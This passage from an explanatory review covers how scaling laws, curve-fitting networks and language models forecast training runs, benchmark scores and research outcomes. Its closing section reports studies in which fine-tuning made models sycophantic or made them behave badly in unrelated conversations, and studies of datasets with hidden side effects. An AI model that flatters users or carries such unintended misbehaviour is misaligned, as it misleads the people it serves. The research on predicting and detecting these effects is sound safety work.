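The small runs also need good settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character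 of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tries only a few combinations at every size, the small models will tend to fall further short of their best, which can make the gain from size look larger than it is.

With careful preparation, forecasts of loss can be very accurate. *About Delphi*, a page from the open research project Marin, describes a series of language models built to test this. Marin published a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than the model's training run, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. Outside language, *Predict before you train* (2026) forecast the loss of five particle-physics models trained with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the forecast, and the largest error was 0.66%.

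Percentage errors can make such forecasts look better than they are, because the floor may make up most of the loss. With a loss of 2.5 and a floor of 2.0, an error of 1% is 0.025, or about a quarter of the gain from the first doubling in the example above. The choice of formula can affect errors on this scale. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), two formulas fitted to the same runs had average errors of 1.34% and 0.79% on larger models.

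### Continuing the curve of one run

A developer who has only the start of one training run can fit a power law to it, but a single best-fitting curve doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that a flat curve may mean either that a model has almost finished improving or that it has not yet started.

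Bayesian methods address this by considering many possible curves. The developer first specifies a prior, which describes which curves are plausible before there are any results. The method then gives more weight to curves that match the observed start of the run, and the spread of their continuations provides a probability distribution for the result. In 2015, Domhan and colleagues did this with weighted sums of standard growth curves, but the calculation was slow.

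Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) replaced the calculation with a neural network, LC-PFN, in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They trained it on 10 million artificial curves, generated from three types of formula with random noise. The network saw the start of each curve and learned to give a high probability to the curve's actual value at a later point. Given a real run, it divides the possible results into 1,000 ranges and returns a probability for each. This takes about 0.05 seconds, compared with more than 100 seconds for the most accurate version of the older calculation.

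LC-PFN matched or beat the older method on most of 20,000 real curves, though it had learned only from artificial ones. Its forecasts depend on the prior, which contained only fairly simple improving curves. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a similar network on artificial curves that can change slope suddenly or get worse for a while before improving again.

### Do the intervals contain the results?

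When a method forecasts a distribution, researchers can also test how often the results fall within its intervals. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* for NeuNeu, a network that predicts a language model's later accuracy on 66 tasks from the first 20% of its training. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results, though these results are far from independent because the tasks share the same training runs. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nearly all of its 95% intervals for benchmark scores contained the observed score, although the intervals for two benchmarks were wide.

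Developers often calculate intervals by resampling the training runs, refitting the law to each sample and measuring how much the forecasts vary. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that these intervals are too narrow because they show the uncertainty of the fitted curve, but not how far a new run may fall from it. It recommends conformal prediction, which uses the errors of earlier forecasts. Suppose a developer has forecast 19 large runs, and the forecasts ranged from 2% too low to 3% too high. If the new run is comparable to the others, its error has a 90% chance of falling within that range, so the interval would run from about 3% below the new forecast to 2% above it. The earlier forecasts should extrapolate in the same direction as the new one, for example from small models to large ones. The guarantee is weakest for a run much larger than any before it, because no comparable errors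 exist.

### Predictions made for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an influential early test. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data, by fitting a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The report calls the prediction highly accurate and shows it in a graph, but does not state the error.

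OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short Python functions, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. If *P* is a model's chance of solving a problem and *C* is the training compute, the formula was

average of −ln *P* = α*C*^(−*k*)

OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

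The 15 hardest problems were not in any group. The formula needs an estimate of each small model's chance of success, and very low chances are hard to measure. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts will usually produce no successes, giving an estimate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. So the test left out the problems where a developer would most want to know whether a larger model would gain a new ability.

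The trend reversed on another task, Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better, so extrapolating the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Why loss is a poor guide to task accuracy

Marin predicted the largest Delphi model's loss to within 0.2%, but its accuracy on school maths problems was forecast less well. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard law to the smaller models' accuracy on these problems. The resulting forecast for the largest model was off by 13 percentage points, against a true score of 25.9%. Adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute reduced the error only to 12 points.

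One cause is that scoring often has a threshold. Suppose a maths problem needs 20 correct steps, and a model gets each step right independently with the same probability. Raising that probability from 80% to 90% increases the share of problems solved from 1% to 12%, and at 95% the share is 36%. Steady improvement on individual steps therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then climbs quickly. A developer who has tested only small models has only near-zero scores, which show no trend to extrapolate.

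On a multiple-choice question, a model may raise the probability of the right option from 30% to 40% and still answer wrongly because it gives 45% to another option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this probability on wrong options as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. The loss on ordinary text does not show how a model divides its probability among a test's options.

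Hu and colleagues tested how much a perfect forecast of loss would help. They fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy for each task, then supplied the true future loss. The accuracy forecasts were still off by 3.56 points on average. NeuNeu wasn't given the future loss, but its average error was lower, at 1.99 points, because it used the model's earlier accuracy on the task and the probabilities of individual tokens instead of only their average.

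Not every task has a usable trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published data and found that a linear trend, after a transformation, fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

### Predicting accuracy from small models

Some recent methods skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy *Q* directly from training compute:

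−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

For example, if accuracy is 50% and α is 0.3, doubling the compute raises accuracy to 57%, and doubling it again raises it to 63%. For multiple-choice tests, the paper first rescales accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. It argues that predicting loss and then converting it to accuracy compounds the errors of both steps.

Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula on 12 benchmarks with models that used up to 6.7 times as much compute as those in the fit. The average error was 2.0 points, part of which may be sampling error in the measured scores. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on school maths problems. These are good forecasts, but they extend less than three doublings of compute beyond the fit, and the researchers fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance.

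Van Adrichem and colleagues developed a forecasting method for models that score near zero. They give each model varying amounts of help, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden. Even small models then solve some problems, and accuracy rises smoothly with both the help and the model's size. One formula describes both effects, and setting the help to zero in it gives a forecast of accuracy on the original test.

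The best version of the method predicted the largest Delphi model's maths score to within 3 points, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. In this version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each token the smaller model wrote. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. The method requires correct solutions or a stronger model, so it is harder to apply to problems nobody has solved.

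### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually has a score with an upper limit, such as the share of maths problems solved. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore use an S-shaped curve in place of a power law:

score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The forecast came from fitting the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, leaving out the unstable beginning. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. The run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and stayed close to the forecast.

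That extrapolates over only one doubling, and a longer extrapolation is riskier. Suppose, for example, that *R*₀ is 20%, *A* is 60%, *M* is 10,000 GPU-hours and *B* is 1. The score is 33.3% at 5,000 GPU-hours, 40% at 10,000 and 46.7% at 20,000. A straight line that adds 6.7 points per doubling fits these three scores equally well. At 40,000 GPU-hours the line is only 1.3 points above the curve, but at 160,000 the line gives 66.7% and the curve gives 57.6%.

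*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared these two formulas on real training runs. Both fitted the observed part of each run almost perfectly. In mathematics, their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the observed compute. Forecasts for coding and planning were more variable because training was noisier.

Khatri and colleagues also found that training methods have different ceilings. For instance, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A method that leads early may fall behind with more training, so a developer who compares methods only on short runs could choose the wrong one.

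### Changes that break a forecast

Most training runs change the learning rate on a schedule. In the largest Delphi run, it rose during the first 10% of training, stayed constant, and fell during the last 20%. Lowering the learning rate usually causes an extra drop in loss. A curve fitted to the first 20% of such a run includes the unusual early period, when the rate is rising, but not the drop at the end. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues point out that if a curve is flat while the learning rate is still rising, the model has not necessarily stopped learning. Some newer scaling laws therefore include the schedule.

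The schedule also affects laws fitted across runs. Lourie and colleagues reduced the squared error of their forecasts by 98% when they lowered the learning rate towards the end of the small runs.

A change in training data can make loss a poor guide to ability. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their designs differ. But a model trained on more computer code might have a higher loss on ordinary text and still be better at programming. Small runs are therefore more useful for choosing a model's design than for choosing its data, unless the developer can measure the relevant tasks directly.

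### Tools that stop runs or ask for more data

Developers or specialised tools made nearly all of these forecasts, rather than the model whose performance was being predicted. For example, GPT-4's developers predicted its loss, and LC-PFN forecasts the training of other models.

Automatic systems can still act on such forecasts. Adriaensen and colleagues stopped a training run when LC-PFN put its chance of ever beating the best earlier result at 5% or less. On 45 of 53 tasks, this found good models two to six times as fast as finishing every run. On all three tasks from one collection of image classifiers, it failed because it stopped runs too early. The classifiers' learning curves probably caused this, since they had a bend that was missing from the artificial curves used to train LC-PFN. A simpler rule, which stops a run once it no longer improves, also failed on these tasks.

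Other systems use forecasts to divide computing time between runs. Freeze-Thaw pauses runs and selects which to resume, and DyHPO predicts only the next step of each run before selecting one to continue. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) applies early stopping to the small runs needed for a scaling law. Many widely used tools still rely on successive halving, which trains all candidates briefly, drops the worst and repeats. This method needs no forecast, but it can drop a candidate that improves slowly at first and would have finished best.

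The same approach can be used to decide whether more data is worth using. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) describes a method that trains on part of a dataset, fits a power law and predicts the accuracy after training on the full dataset. It uses more data only if the predicted gain exceeds a chosen minimum. If accuracy is 88% now and the minimum gain is 1 point, the method would use more data with a forecast of 89.2% but stop with a forecast of 88.6%.

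## Can language models forecast training runs?

Curve-fitting programs such as LC-PFN use only the numbers in a run's log. A language model can also read the settings and the code, and it may have learned from research papers how similar runs usually go. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark called Tea Leaves to test whether this extra information improves its forecasts. The benchmark contains 682 real language-model training runs, including 150 of pretraining (general training on large amounts of text), 150 of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples) and 150 of reinforcement learning. The other 232 are community runs, whose logs 184 authors posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

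### The task and the score

The forecaster receives the first 20% of a curve, usually as ten averages, with the settings, a description and excerpts of the code. It predicts the curve at eight later points, from 30% of the run to the end. For each point it gives a median and a range that should contain the result 80% of the time.

The skill score compares the average error of the median forecasts with the average error from repeating the last observed value, so a score of 0 means no improvement on this baseline. Zhao and colleagues take the geometric mean of the error ratios across runs and subtract it from 1. If the ratio is 0.25 on one run and 1.5 on another, the geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5), or 0.61, and the skill score is 0.39.

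In one example, the loss of a very small model fell from 11.21 to 6.79 in the first fifth of its training. Claude Opus 5 predicted a final loss of 4.98, with a range from 4.48 to 5.50, and the actual loss was 5.14. Its average error over all eight points was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last value. When it was given only the curve, its average error was 0.58.

### Smooth losses and noisy rewards

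Zhao and colleagues tested 11 language models in the main comparison. The table shows the skill scores of the two strongest and of LC-PFN, the best curve fitter.

| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

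The language models had little or no advantage on pretraining and fine-tuning runs, which produce fairly smooth loss curves. Across both kinds of run, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and LC-PFN scored 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. But on a sample of 100 loss curves, the language models kept most of their skill when they saw only the first 10% of each run, while LC-PFN lost more than half of its skill.

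The runs with reinforcement learning mostly log rewards, which can fluctuate as much as they rise. Repeating the last value is hard to beat on such curves. The two language models' lead over LC-PFN is too large to be chance. Other language models did much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on reinforcement learning, because it predicted that rewards would keep rising. In about half of its forecasts, its medians fell outside the range of values that the run ever reached.

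Giving Claude Opus 5 the experiment's description and code raised its score on reinforcement learning from 0.33 to 0.43 but lowered its score on fine-tuning by 0.19. Most of that decline came from runs that went through the same examples several times. When told about the repetition, Claude Opus 5 nearly always mentioned memorisation or overfitting in its explanation. This is a real effect of training, but the model badly overestimated its size, typically forecasting 2.7 times the actual further drop in loss. In one run, the loss fell from 0.625 to 0.526. Claude Opus 5 predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 when it also had the description and code.

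All the methods lost most of their skill on the community runs, whose logs are sparse and noisy. Each average shown to a forecaster typically covered 7 logged values, compared with 59 for the pretraining and fine-tuning runs. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the denser logs to this level and added noise, even the best smooth curve fitted with hindsight became nearly as inaccurate as on the community runs. The scores of 0.30 and 0.31 may be slightly too high because some facts about the learning rate given to the forecasters came from the complete log, including the part they had to predict.

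A language model might also have seen some of these public runs in training. To check, Zhao and colleagues collected 129 runs created after the models they tested. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.74 on these runs and LC-PFN scored 0.64, so memory can't explain the models' skill. But a simple program made of decision trees and trained on earlier runs scored 0.76. Most of the later runs were smooth pretraining curves, and a developer with past logs may not need a language model to forecast those.

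### Are the stated ranges calibrated?

GPT-5.6 Sol's 80% ranges were close to calibrated. They contained the final value in 80% of 308 runs, and they contained 85% of the values across the predicted points of the reinforcement learning runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained only 69% of the values on reinforcement learning, which fits its excessive optimism. LC-PFN's ranges contained 53% on a separate set of 350 runs.

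Coverage doesn't penalise wide ranges, so Zhao and colleagues also compared forecasters by quantile loss. For the upper end of an 80% range, a result one unit above the bound adds 0.9 to the loss, and a result one unit below adds 0.1. A forecaster therefore does best by placing the bound where 10% of results will exceed it. Ranking the methods by this loss often gave a different order from ranking them by the error of their medians, so the method with the most accurate medians may not have the most useful ranges. The rank correlation between the two orders averaged 0.68 and fell to 0.26 for one group of fine-tuning runs.

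Even calibrated ranges can be a poor basis for choosing between runs. In a sweep, a developer trains several versions of a model with different settings to find the best. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol's ranges to calculate each run's chance of finishing first, and chose the run with the highest chance in each of 33 sweeps. The chosen runs had an average chance of 42% and finished first in 15 of the sweeps (45%), so the probabilities were about right. But choosing whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark found the winner in 23 sweeps.

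### Runs that are going to fail

A forecaster could save the most computing time by recognising runs that will fail, for instance because the reward collapses or the loss jumps and never recovers. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both distinguished failing runs from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.73. When it was 10% away, the AUROC fell to 0.67 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.61 for Claude Opus 5.

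In a test closer to real use, each method checked the runs at up to four points and could raise one alarm per run. The researchers set its threshold to allow a false alarm on one healthy run in five. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36% of the failures and Claude Opus 5 caught 29%, while decision trees that used only statistics of the curve caught 41%. (One simple threshold caught 51%, but it used the same measure that defined 38 of the failures.)

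These alarms would be hard to use when failures are rare. If 5% of a developer's 1,000 runs failed, GPT-5.6 Sol would catch 18 of the 50 failures and raise false alarms on about 190 healthy runs.

### Related runs, tools and practice

Showing models the curves of related runs improved their forecasts far more than extra effort did. Zhao and colleagues stored 1,726 past runs in a database. For each new run, they added to the prompt the complete curves of the three stored runs with the most similar settings, excluding any from the same sweep. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39% and Claude Opus 5's by 42%. GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly benefit from a database of only 17 runs or from three runs chosen at random, so the added runs have to be similar. On 11% to 16% of the questions, retrieval more than doubled the error.

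The gain does not require a language model. Given the same three curves and numerical settings, FT-PFN, a relative of LC-PFN that can also use settings, scored 0.82, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Letting the models work as agents helped much less. They could read files and run Python for up to twenty turns, and in one version also search for papers and code. Claude Opus 5's skill on fine-tuning runs rose by 0.09 with the tools and by 0.11 when it could also search, but it did not clearly improve on other runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve on any. The agents cost roughly 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer. In a pilot with 250 attempts, they usually fitted a formula to the curve and never changed a forecast after writing it down.

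Models can learn some of this skill from logs of past runs. A small, 2-billion-parameter model was trained on 918 runs for about an hour on one chip. It then scored 0.69 on pretraining and 0.61 on fine-tuning, about as well as Claude Opus 5. On reinforcement learning it scored −0.33, worse than repeating the last value. A later version, trained longer and on 8,691 runs, scored 0.22 on a different set of reinforcement learning runs, where LC-PFN scored −0.09.

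### Knowing what a setting does

A forecaster can do well on most runs by extending the curve, without understanding what any setting does. Zhao and colleagues tested for this understanding by showing models two complete curves from the same sweep and two sets of settings, then asking which settings produced which curve. The five best models averaged 82% to 86% correct, while three others, including Claude Haiku 4.5, were at chance.

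The best models made little use of this knowledge when they forecast. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 predict each curve from its first 20% under both sets of settings. They then matched each curve to the settings whose forecast came closer. The match was right only 49% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47% for Claude Opus 5. On loss curves, swapping the settings moved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts by only 14% of the gap between the two real curves. When the model wasn't shown the start of the curve, the same swap moved them by 106% of the gap. Once the model has part of a curve, it seems to extend that curve and largely ignore the settings.

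Zhao and colleagues tested whether forecasters could use knowledge that the early training curve doesn't provide. They trained 72 small models for 500 steps each. In half of them, the code froze the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, from step 150 onwards. The forecasters saw only the first 100 steps. For pairs of runs that differed only in the freeze, the forecasters predicted which run would end with the lower loss.

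When given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each chose the correct run in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at step 100 was correct in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted an average loss increase of 0.098 from the change, close to the measured 0.116. In 33 pairs where the runs differed in when the learning rate began to fall, Claude Opus 5 was correct 73% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 45%.

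Freezing the embeddings always made the result worse, so a rule that any described change does harm would also have got all 36 pairs in the first sweep right. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a second sweep of 72 models. In 18 pairs, one run froze the embeddings after the observed part of training. In the other 18, both runs froze them early and one unfroze them later, which lowered the final loss. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on all 36 pairs and Claude Opus 5 on 35, while the rule would have been right on half. The models' predictions therefore tracked the direction of the effect, but this was a single mechanism with a large effect, and most changes that researchers try have smaller and less predictable effects.

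### Choosing which runs to continue

A developer running a sweep mainly needs to rank the runs correctly. Zhao and colleagues replayed past sweeps, stopping every run at 20% and continuing only those with the best forecasts. In ten pretraining sweeps from two projects, they could continue just the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first, and the average gap between its final loss and the sweep's best was within 1% of the sweep's loss range. Getting equally close by continuing the runs that were leading at 20% required keeping more of them, so GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts saved 34% of the total training in one project and 43% in the other.

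The language models did less well in the rest of the replay. When Zhao and colleagues continued a quarter of the runs in each sweep, the models' choices were better than the runs leading at that point in 26 comparisons, worse in 141 and equally good in 366. No model's choices were significantly better than the leading runs on any group of sweeps. The savings above come from the most favourable cases.

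More accurate forecasts do not always lead to better choices. On the larger project's sweeps, Claude Opus 5 had a higher skill score than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.80 compared with 0.75), but the single run it would have continued ended much further from the best run than GPT-5.6 Sol's choice. An error shared by every run in a sweep lowers the skill score without changing the ranking, while much smaller errors that differ between runs can put the wrong run first.

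Asking a model which of two training runs will do better may work better than comparing its separate forecasts for each run. On 17 of the pairs that differed in when the learning rate began to fall, Claude Opus 5 chose the better run 82% of the time when asked directly, while its separate forecasts put the same runs in the right order only 47% of the time.

### Which research idea will work?

Researchers also have to choose between ideas before there is a training curve to read. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models descriptions of two ideas with the same goal and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. Models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers. The paper's own system, trained for the task, was right 63.6% of the time in a test of how well it generalises. *Teaching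 Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained much smaller models to make the same kind of choice, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards.

An accuracy of 64% is far below the perfect score on the frozen embeddings, although those results came from newer models. Comparing training runs was also easier, because the two runs in each pair differed by only one well-understood change, whereas two research ideas can differ in many ways whose effects partly cancel. Researchers could still save computing time by using a system that is right 64% of the time to choose which experiment to run first, as long as they don't rely on it to discard ideas.

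### The progress of research agents

When a research agent repeatedly edits and tests a program, its best score so far forms a kind of learning curve too. Zhao and colleagues collected such curves from 13 public sources and asked for forecasts after an agent had used 5% to 20% of its budget of time, money or attempts.

No forecaster predicted a single agent's run better than repeating the last value did. Across 47 tasks from eight sources, the skill scores were −0.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol, −0.05 for Claude Opus 5 and −0.08 for LC-PFN. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a full description of the task and the agent raised its error by 27%.

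These scores leave out the runs in which the agent never improved again, because repeating the last value then has zero error, which makes the error ratio undefined. On those runs, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a noticeable improvement in 81% of its forecasts and Claude Opus 5 in 85%, compared with 25% for LC-PFN. An agent's best score can stay flat for hours and then jump when the agent finds a better approach, and it is hard to predict from the early part of the curve when that will happen.

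Forecasts improved when the models saw all the runs on a task together. Given the first 20% of every run, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 predicted the median final score with a skill of 0.33 and 0.34, about the same as a simple statistical method (0.33). The two models were better at ranking about 100 tasks by how much improvement was still to come. The Spearman correlation with the actual ranking was 0.72 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.69 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.54 for the best other method, which used decision trees.

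Such a ranking could help a developer decide which tasks deserve more agents. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the correlation was only 0.42 with two runs per task and rose to 0.63 with eight, so the developer first has to run several attempts at each task. The language models' advantage is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues did not directly test the difference between the correlations, and given only the first 10% of each run, the decision trees (0.65) did about as well as Claude Opus 5 (0.66).

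### Forecasting one's own fine-tuning

The forecasters in Tea Leaves read training logs from other systems. No published study appears to have scored a language model's forecast of how much further training would improve its own accuracy. The closest tests concern unwanted side effects of fine-tuning. For example, training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code.

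In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a certain fault clearly more common. One such fault is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 faults with multiple-choice questions before and after. The test set had 426 cases from the five most capable models, and the fault became more common in about 22% of them.

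Each of the five models also forecast the effects of its own fine-tuning, using the same description and 100 training examples that outside models received. These self-forecasts were worse than chance. Outside models were not much better, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. This is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because some of the outside models were stronger. But if the models have private information about how training would change them, they did not use it successfully here.

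A forecaster may also have little private information to use. Chen and colleagues found that the dataset mattered more than the model, so a forecaster mostly has to judge the data. In their best method, a language model inspects the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A formula then combines these ratings with how often the behaviour appeared after other training runs and how common it was in the target model before training. The method reached an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134, compared with a Brier score of about 0.17 for always forecasting 22%.

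Outside models can do well at identifying which side effect a dataset has. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. On 64 of these datasets, machine learning researchers identified an effect in 63% of trials and a leading language model did so in 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Every dataset in the collection had passed a test for having an effect, so forecasters did not have to judge whether there would be one, unlike those in the study by Chen and colleagues.

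Predicting the size of an effect is even harder. Without training the model, the method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) estimated that Qwen2.5-32B would show one unintended behaviour 23% of the time after fine-tuning. The actual rate was 63%. The forecast got the direction right, and in tests on another model the method took less than a third of the computing time of fine-tuning.

Developers could try to train models to forecast their own behaviour better, but that training can also change the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models trained to predict their own responses got better at it, but their responses also changed. In one test, the responses became more typical of other models, which made them easier to predict without any self-knowledge. The paper therefore compares each model's predictions with its behaviour after this training instead of before.

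Reporting a change after it has happened may be easier for models than forecasting it. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models learned to explain their own behaviour while other training was changing it, and their explanations kept up with the changes without new labelled examples. A developer could use such reports to notice side effects during training, but only after running the training that caused them.
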